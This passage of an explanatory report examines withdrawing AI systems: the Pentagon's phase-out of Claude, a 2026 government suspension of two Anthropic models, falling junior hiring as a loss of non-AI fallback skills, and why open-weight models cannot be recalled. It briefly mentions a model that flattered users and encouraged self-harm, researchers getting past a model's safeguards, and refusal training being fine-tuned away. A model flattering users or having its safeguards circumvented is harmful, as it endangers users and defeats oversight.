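Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Fortune (2026) reports that no other AI model had permission to run there until early 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled realising that troops could be at risk if the model went down or refused a request during a fight. He said the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to find themselves "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

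### From the order to the last workload

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic to back down, President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 5 March, "effective immediately" (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). But it allowed six months to phase Claude out, so the phase-out was due to finish by late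 August or early September.

Some contractors moved much faster. Capital Brief reported that defence technology companies were already replacing Claude with other services within a week of the announcement. They wanted to protect large defence contracts, and they presumably had fewer classified systems to change.

Many Pentagon users didn't want to switch from Claude. Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to switch slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

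That bet could make sense for one office and still be bad for the organisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving an office's work off Claude takes 1,000 hours, and its manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will lift the order first. Waiting would then save 400 hours on average. But if every office waits and the order stands, they will all need the same few security reviewers in the last month.

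The replacement models arrived gradually:

- On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- In May, Andrew Mapes of Stanley's office said that more models would become available within a few months. The department planned to offer them at every level of classification (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)).
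- In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
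- In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

The Pentagon therefore missed its six-month target, probably by only about a month. The legal fight continued after the migration ended. An appeals court upheld the designation in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and 17 former officials then asked it to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

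Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company, Palantir, earns a great deal from Maven. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. The users who complained in the spring had their own reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep a tool they knew. Neither side cited a fair comparison, which would have given both models the same tasks and counted the errors.

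The complaints and the praise may both be accurate, because AI companies released better models between March and September. Switching suppliers can get easier while an organisation waits, because rival models improve. But returning to non-AI work usually gets harder, because staff forget how to do it and leave.

### Why it took so long

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, and Palantir says its software works with many models. Four other things delayed the move.

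- **No second model had approval.** OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but a signed contract doesn't give anyone a working model. Michael said he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily", because classified systems take a lot of work to connect to.
- **Security reviews are slow.** Kahn said that even getting Microsoft Office installed at the Pentagon takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.
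- **People had built things around Claude.** Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers faced losing agents they had made to search large amounts of data.
- **Staff had learned Claude's weaknesses.** Each model makes characteristic mistakes, and experienced users know which answers to check twice. Kahn worried that people would go on looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

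The migration took at least several months less than Saunders estimated. His estimate may have been for an ordinary replacement, whereas this one had the defence secretary's attention. Reviewers may also have worked faster or accepted less testing than usual. If they accepted less testing, faults could appear later.

Preparation could shorten most of these steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security review takes four months, rebuilding workflows takes two and retraining staff takes one, one after another. The swap then takes seven months. An organisation that already has a second approved model needs three months, and one that also keeps its workflows running on both models needs one month. The Pentagon now has several approved models, so its next swap should be quicker than its first.

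The Pentagon could migrate slowly only because Claude kept working in the meantime. Sources told Reuters that the military was still using it after the blacklisting, including to support operations in the conflict with Iran. Officials had called the supplier a national security risk, yet they evidently preferred keeping its model for months to doing without one. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt and its model had stopped overnight, or if someone had found that Claude was corrupting intelligence reports, restoration would still have taken months. Saunders and the other contractors were describing a costly withdrawal, but the phase-out did not test the kind of sudden outage that first alarmed Michael.

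### What Maven replaced

Taking Claude out of Maven left the rest of Maven running. Working without any AI would be much harder, because Maven replaced older systems and the people who operated them. Stanley said in March that staff used to do the same targeting work in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections from one to another by hand. By September, the Pentagon's AI chief put the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

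The number of people needed fell even more sharply. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, so the ratio in a war may be less than a hundred to one. But even at ten to one, a headquarters that lost Maven would need 180 more trained people to do the work of its 20.

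The language model accounts for only part of this gain. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and that language models made it five times faster again. If the two effects multiply, the whole system is fifty times faster than the old methods. Removing the language model without a replacement would cut the speed to a fifth, still ten times faster than before Maven, while removing both kinds of AI would cut it to a fiftieth. On these figures, which are one official's estimate, the Pentagon could probably have managed with slower targeting and no language model in Maven, but it would have much more trouble giving up Maven altogether.

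Whether a fiftieth of the speed would be enough depends on the minimum service the military needs. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as it could have managed before. The minimum may be lower, since that rate was a peak and American forces fought earlier wars without Maven. But the minimum rises if commanders write war plans that assume 1,000 targets a day, or if an enemy's own AI lets it move faster.

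A return to the older systems would also depend on whether they still run. As with Britain's copper exchanges, an idle system is much easier to revive than a dismantled one. Maven automates tasks that soldiers used to do on older software such as the Command Post Computing Environment, and in February 2026 the Army began training instructors to teach Maven (U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). If the Army cuts back lessons on the older software to make room, new officers will know only Maven.

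The Pentagon committed further to Maven while it was removing Claude. Under a memo of 9 March, Maven was to become a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, which would put it at roughly 80,000. The military now depends less on any one AI model and more on the platform that connects them. Replacing Palantir would probably take more work than replacing Anthropic, because the data feeds, maps and strike procedures would all have to move.

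In one small return to non-AI work, staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel, an official told Reuters. Some people could therefore still do these tasks without Claude, but the official's account doesn't show how many searches they completed, how many they dropped or whether they found the same things.

### Two models switched off in an evening

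The second withdrawal began at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Blocking only some customers was impractical because customers of many nationalities shared the same cloud service, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

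Anthropic later said the government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. On 30 June, the company announced that Fable 5 was widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

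| | Pentagon phase-out | June directive |
|---|---|---|
| What users lost | All Anthropic models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| How long they had used it | More than a year on classified networks | Three days for Fable 5 |
| Time from order to removal | About seven months | A few hours |
| What could take over | Models from other companies, after approval | Older Claude models and rival products, at once |

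Anthropic could disable its own models in an evening because it did not have to keep anyone's service running, whereas the Pentagon had to maintain service and so needed to find a replacement first. The difference in speed has little to do with how much users depended on the models.

There is little evidence that the ban caused harm in June. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had signed an open letter calling on the government to reverse it. They argued that the ban disarmed the people who protect computer systems while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with GLM-5.2, a model beyond the order's reach. The signatories know the field, and defenders benefit from a better tool for finding flaws. But Stan's report appeared three days after the shutdown, and the signatories were warning about what might happen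 rather than documenting attacks that defenders had failed to stop.

Serious disruption would have been surprising. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for a firm to dismiss staff, scrap older software or lose the ability to work without the model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider how deeply they had built AI models into their tools and what they might need to do to keep operating. That advice would matter much more if a government withdrew a model that firms had used for three years.

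### What a second supplier can and can't cover

Both cases show that an organisation can remove one AI supplier, even from a military at war, if it has enough time. Other models replaced Claude each time, so neither case tested whether the work could be done without AI.

A manager might reply that organisations will nearly always need only to switch suppliers, since most problems affect one company at a time. An approved second model would have spared the Pentagon most of its trouble, and keeping one ready costs far less than keeping 2,000 people's skills current. Michael drew the same lesson, telling Vincent that the "number one idea is to get multiple models".

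For problems that affect one supplier, this reply is right. Its limit appears when something could disable all the suppliers together. Let p be the yearly chance that any one supplier fails for its own reasons, c the yearly chance of a problem that takes out every leading model, and n the number of suppliers an organisation can switch between. If the separate failures are independent, then:

chance of losing every model = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

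With invented values of 5% for p and 1% for c, an organisation with one supplier has a 5.95% chance of losing all its AI in a given year. A second supplier cuts this to 1.25%. A third cuts it only to 1.01%, and no number of suppliers can bring it below 1%, so only people or non-AI systems can cover the remaining risk. The formula slightly understates the benefit of extra suppliers because it counts two failures in the same year as a total loss, even if they happen months apart.

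The events of June suggest that c is not negligible. Anthropic said the abilities that worried the government were already available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to a passage quoted in legost.in's *The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ban*. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it made the directive look arbitrary. But if it was right, a government applying the same standard to everyone would have had to restrict several companies' models at once. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. A firm hoping to replace one company's newest model with the other's would have found both restricted.

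In that case, firms could go back to slightly older models, which remained on sale. This would not work if the older models had the same defect. Kim and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and The Information reported one security weakness in four companies' coding agents. If a weakness of that kind let an enemy feed false detections through any language model on a classified network, having ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini approved would not help. The Pentagon would have to run Maven without a language model. It did not report trying this during the seven months it spent replacing Claude.

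## Junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI

If the Pentagon ever had to do Maven's work without AI, it would need people who had learned the older methods, and some of them leave every year. Similarly, any profession that relies heavily on AI has its current experts as a fallback and needs juniors to replace them. A fall in junior hiring can warn of losing this fallback earlier than any skill test could, because the current experts would keep doing well on the test until they leave.

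### A shortage that takes eight years to appear

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 40 of them leave and 40 juniors start training, which takes eight years. Employers then hand much of the junior work to AI and cut the intake to 10 a year. The number of experts follows a simple rule:

experts next year = experts this year − 40 + juniors who started eight years earlier

For the first eight years, the juniors hired before the cut keep qualifying at the old rate, so the number of experts stays at 1,000. After that, it falls by 30 a year. If employers notice the decline in year 12 and go back to hiring 40 juniors a year, the first of them won't qualify until year 20.

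| Year | Juniors in training | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 80 | 880 |
| 20 | 320 | 640 |

Even then, hiring 40 juniors a year only stops the decline. To return to 1,000 experts by year 32, the profession would have to hire 70 juniors a year from year 12, with fewer experts to teach them.

Several things could slow the decline in a real profession. If 4% of the experts left each year instead of a fixed 40, about 710 would remain in year 20. Experts might also retire later, and employers might shorten the training. But during the first eight years, counting the experts or testing their skills would reveal no problem, even as the number of trainees fell by three quarters.

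### What American payroll records show

The best-known evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors because of AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and updated since. They used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by published ratings of how far a language model could take over their tasks.

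OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Together these give the study's headline figure:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and the number of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Earlier versions of the study reported shortfalls of 13% and 16% for young people, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the current calculation, the shortfall rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later.

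Employers reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young people already in those jobs did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on Claude use, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by the kind of knowledge they require. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal, written knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. These are only correlations, but if employers are keeping people with know-how that AI lacks while hiring fewer people who could acquire it, they are preserving their ability to work without AI for now but will lose some of it as those workers leave.

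Two other sources report similar results. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used US government employment records, which cover far more employers than ADP's records do. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level postings in the United States also fell, by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose. People with more than ten years' experience submitted 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs. An employer that hires one of these applicants fills an entry-level post without training a new expert, unless the applicant is changing careers.

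So far, junior employment has fallen much less than in the example. If the profession's intake fell by 11%, from 40 to about 36, it would still have about 950 experts in year 20. If employers began cutting in 2023 and training takes eight years, as in the example, the number of newly qualified experts would start to fall in 2031.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

Payroll records show which occupations are exposed to AI but not which firms use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to fill this gap with LinkedIn profiles of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms (3.7%) had done so, and they accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

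Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 until early 2023, when the two began to diverge. After six quarters, junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead aligned firms by the date of their first AI job advert, they found no difference in the two years before it and an 8% fall in the two years after. Most of the decline again came from slower hiring.

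Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a different conclusion in Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support, and linked the answers to official employment records. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States. But by December 2024, it had fallen no further at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. The result was the same for workplaces that also provided company chatbots and training.

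The Danish estimates are precise enough to set a limit on AI's role. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the share of jobs held by early-career workers could have fallen by at most a third of a percentage point because of that policy. About 43% of workplaces had such a policy:

largest fall that adoption could explain = 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so firms' adoption of chatbots could account for at most about a quarter of it.

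Timing doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because the American decline had reached 9% by about the middle of 2024. The difference in how they define an adopter may matter more. A firm that hires someone to build AI into its operations is probably changing more of its work than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. Firms may also have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that expectations played a part, since the decline began so soon after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such cuts would make their estimates too small.

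### Rival explanations

The job market was also changing in other ways at about the same time. Employers in exposed occupations had hired heavily during the pandemic, and US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) propose interest rates as an alternative explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggested to him that something else was responsible. Remote work is one possible cause, presumably because juniors are harder to train at a distance.

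Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The figures below show how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
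| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, though Tucker estimates that they could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in the government data. Accounting for remote work reduces the gap slightly. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much more, but they used online profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls.

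The adjustment for education has the largest effect, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The interpretation depends on why graduate employment is weak. If the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' education, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge taught at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

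Earlier over-hiring also explains part of the decline. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and they have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so a return to normal can't account for them. However, the early decline shows that exposed occupations could fall relative to others without ChatGPT, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point.

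Broader measures of the job market show little sign of an effect from AI. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the past, that this change began before AI was widely used, and that exposure to AI had no visible link to employment or unemployment. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no general loss of jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a sharp fall in their employment can leave the total almost unchanged.

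Studies that focus on young people are harder to reconcile with it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. Graduates may be finding work in other fields, which would keep their unemployment down but would not train the experts the exposed occupations will need.

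The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the national picture. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in that sample but only about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a national household survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where young people in the survey did better in exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, though changes in the survey's weighting explain part of this. The evidence for a shrinking training pipeline is therefore strong for banks and software companies but weak for hospitals and public offices, where the lack of a fallback could do more harm.

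The cause of the fall in junior hiring matters less for fallback capacity than for the debate about AI and jobs. A junior who wasn't hired in 2024 will be missing from the experienced workforce in 2032, whether the reason was interest rates or AI. The cause matters mainly for predicting whether hiring will recover. Hiring that fell because of interest rates should recover as rates come down, and hiring that fell because firms overestimated AI should recover once they realize their mistake. But if AI can do the junior work, employers have no commercial reason to start hiring juniors again.

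### Juniors who are hired but learn less

Hiring figures also don't measure changes in what juniors do once they have a job. Matt Beane, whose warning about young engineers came up earlier, found an example in surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years observing surgical training at five sites and interviewed people at 13 American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees work beside the surgeon and take on more of the operation as they improve. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do almost everything from a console, so the trainees he studied did much less of the operation.

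Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot. They did it by specialising early, rehearsing with videos and simulators, and operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have. The robot was not AI. The hospitals had not cut their intake, so a count of trainees would not have revealed that most were not becoming competent.

Firms that adopt AI show signs of something similar. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared job adverts with a standard list of work tasks and found that, after 2023, adopters' junior adverts increasingly omitted tasks that AI can do. They found no measurable shift of senior tasks into those adverts. If the adverts describe the jobs accurately, juniors at these firms have lost some of the routine work that people used to learn from, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents, without getting harder work in its place.

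AI may instead help juniors learn faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites research in which novices gained much more from an AI assistant than experienced workers did, partly because it passed on the methods of the best staff. A new analyst with a good assistant can see worked examples and past analyses that used to take months to pick up informally. But juniors can become more productive with the assistant without learning the job. The business consultants who could do new data science tasks with ChatGPT lost that ability when they no longer had it.

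AI can also bring in people from other occupations, whom a count of young workers leaves out. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, particularly to IT support and office work. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education before they can start. Newcomers to IT support may become experts by another route, or they may be able to do the job only while the chatbot works. In the second case, they add to the workforce but not to the number of people who could do the work without AI.

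### Better measures

A profession or a large employer could learn more about its training pipeline by measuring three things:

- **Hours of unaided practice.** This is the time each trainee spends doing the core work without AI. Total hours on the job are a poor substitute, as they were for airline pilots.
- **Pass rates without AI.** Trainees would do a sample of real tasks with the AI switched off, and an expert would mark the results. Comparing each year's trainees with earlier ones at the same stage would show whether AI was helping them learn or doing the learning for them.
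- **The ratio of trainees to retirements.** Counting everyone who leaves the profession, whether or not they retire, the ratio in the example falls from 1 to 0.25 in the first year, eight years before the number of experts changes.

The ratio becomes more useful when it counts only the juniors who will be able to work without AI:

replacement ratio = (juniors hired × share who finish training × share who pass without AI) ÷ experts who leave

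If the profession in the example still hired 40 juniors a year, but only 90% finished training and only half of those could do the work unaided, it would gain 18 usable experts a year and lose 40. Its ratio would be 0.45, even though its hiring had not changed. If AI tutoring helped every junior finish and pass, hiring 30 a year would give a ratio of 0.75, so the profession would be better off than in the first case despite hiring fewer juniors.

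A ratio below 1 may not be a problem if a profession has more experts than it needs for minimum service, or if demand for its work is falling. But the number of experts has to be compared with the number needed without AI, which is usually larger than the number employed with it. If AI lets 500 people do work that would otherwise take 1,000, an employer could see 640 experts in year 20 as a surplus, but it would be 360 short if it had to switch the AI off.

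## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can decide to switch it off for all of its users, so withdrawing it everywhere is strictly impossible in the sense defined earlier. This differs from the case of an employer with too few experts, which can still decide when to switch off its own AI.

### What publishing a model means

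A language model consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful answers, a process that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares to turning dials. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights. Most developers of such models don't release the training data, but users don't need it to run the model.

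A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore change or stop it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a better version, but existing copies would keep working, even on computers with no internet connection.

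Releasing a model's weights is an extreme case of hysteresis, because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed", as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The Chinese company Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself.

### The spread of LLaMA

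In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers, whom it would approve case by case. Early the next month, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies soon spread as torrents, according to CyberScoop. Torrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 linked repositories, according to its published copy of the notice (Meta, 2023). But GitHub could not remove the torrents or the copies already on people's computers.

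A model whose weights are shared with a restricted group can be recalled only if every recipient keeps the file private. Suppose each approved researcher has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 50 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. With 1,000, it is over 99%.

### Stable Diffusion's missing page

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator from 2022. The company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, but later withdrew the request (Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*).

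A more serious reason to remove version 1.5 emerged in December 2023, when Stanford researchers reported child abuse images in a dataset used to train image generators. David Thiel, who wrote the report, later called for developers to stop distributing "tainted models" that could still produce such images. In August 2024, Runway took version 1.5 off Hugging Face, calling this the "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

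Runway's removal of the original page may have put off some casual users, but the model was still easy to find. In July 2025, a user called aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the download page returned an error, and somebody replied with the address of another page with the same content. ZXC172 uploaded a separate copy, labelled as an archive, and notes in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* that the model is several generations out of date.

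### Kimi K3 and Qwen

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model in the world, according to Leung's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026). It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in about three and a half hours. Within about a week, another user had uploaded a copy to Hugging Face.

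Alibaba's Qwen models are smaller and much more widely used. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report, while Alibaba claimed 3 billion (The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*). One automated system can download the same file many times, so neither figure measures the number of users.

Hugging Face also counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, usually by further training or compression, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Anyone trying to withdraw Qwen would have to decide whether to include these derivatives and, if so, find them. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights, but they can't examine the weights of a version that a company keeps on a private server.

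### What developers and governments can still do

**Licence terms** deter users who have something to lose in court. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires any company that sells access to language models, and whose group earns more than $20 million a year, to reach a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. It exempts companies that use the model only internally, and it has no recall clause. Even a stricter licence would become less effective as the model spread because, as Tse and colleagues report, people who upload modified versions don't reliably pass on the original restrictions.

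Takedown requests can slow the spread of a model. About 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), so removing a few popular pages could interrupt most new downloads of a model. But users can upload it again elsewhere. After the website Civitai banned models that imitated real people, which users had used to make sexual images without consent, more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

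**Limits on computing power** matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 uses only about 50 billion of its weights to produce each word or word fragment, but the rest must be quickly accessible because the next word or fragment may need different ones. Holding all 1.56 terabytes in memory would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Governments can restrict sales of such chips, and cloud companies can refuse to rent them to particular customers. Neither measure stops someone who already owns the chips, and small models don't need them. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire, and many of these can run on an ordinary laptop.

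**Safeguards in the weights** travel with every copy, unlike a separate filter, which a user can leave out. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train it further until it complies. Casper and colleagues report that when outside testers attacked models designed to resist this, the best defences held for only several hundred training steps. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, since users can't reactivate knowledge the model never had, but they can still give it the missing information in a document. These safeguards also cover only the dangers the developer anticipated, and any flaw researchers find after release is already in every copy.

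A developer has much more control over a model before it publishes the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could still have withdrawn the model at any point before publishing them.

### How permanent is a release?

Copies may last indefinitely, but people can stop using them. DeepInfra, which runs models for paying customers, replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a newer model "due to low usage" (DeepInfra, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*). Customers had presumably found something better. An old model also adds less danger once anyone can download newer ones that do the same things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes judging a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what is already available.

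Many old models remain popular. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025, according to Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025). By August 2026, no model released that year had reached Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded, although these models had had less time to attract users. Software that downloads a model automatically may keep using an old one for years because nobody has a reason to change it.

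How much a gradual decline helps depends on why someone wants the model gone. Suppose 10 million copies of a model are in use and the number halves every year. After ten years, about 10,000 remain. That almost solves the problem if the concern was that too many businesses relied on a faulty model, but not if it was that criminals could use the model to make abusive images, because they need fewer copies than that.

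The same distinction applies to legal bans. If a flaw in Qwen led banks to approve criminal transfers, regulators could order them to stop using it. Most banks would comply, because they need a licence to operate and auditors inspect their systems. The copies hobbyists still had at home would hardly matter. The hardest part might be finding out which products from the banks' suppliers contained a Qwen derivative.

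Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Anthropic competes with those models and could have profited from the ban he argued against.

Withdrawing an open-weight model from lawful commercial use can therefore be costly but possible, if the businesses using it have something to replace it with, even though recalling every copy is impossible.

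### A copy that nobody can take away

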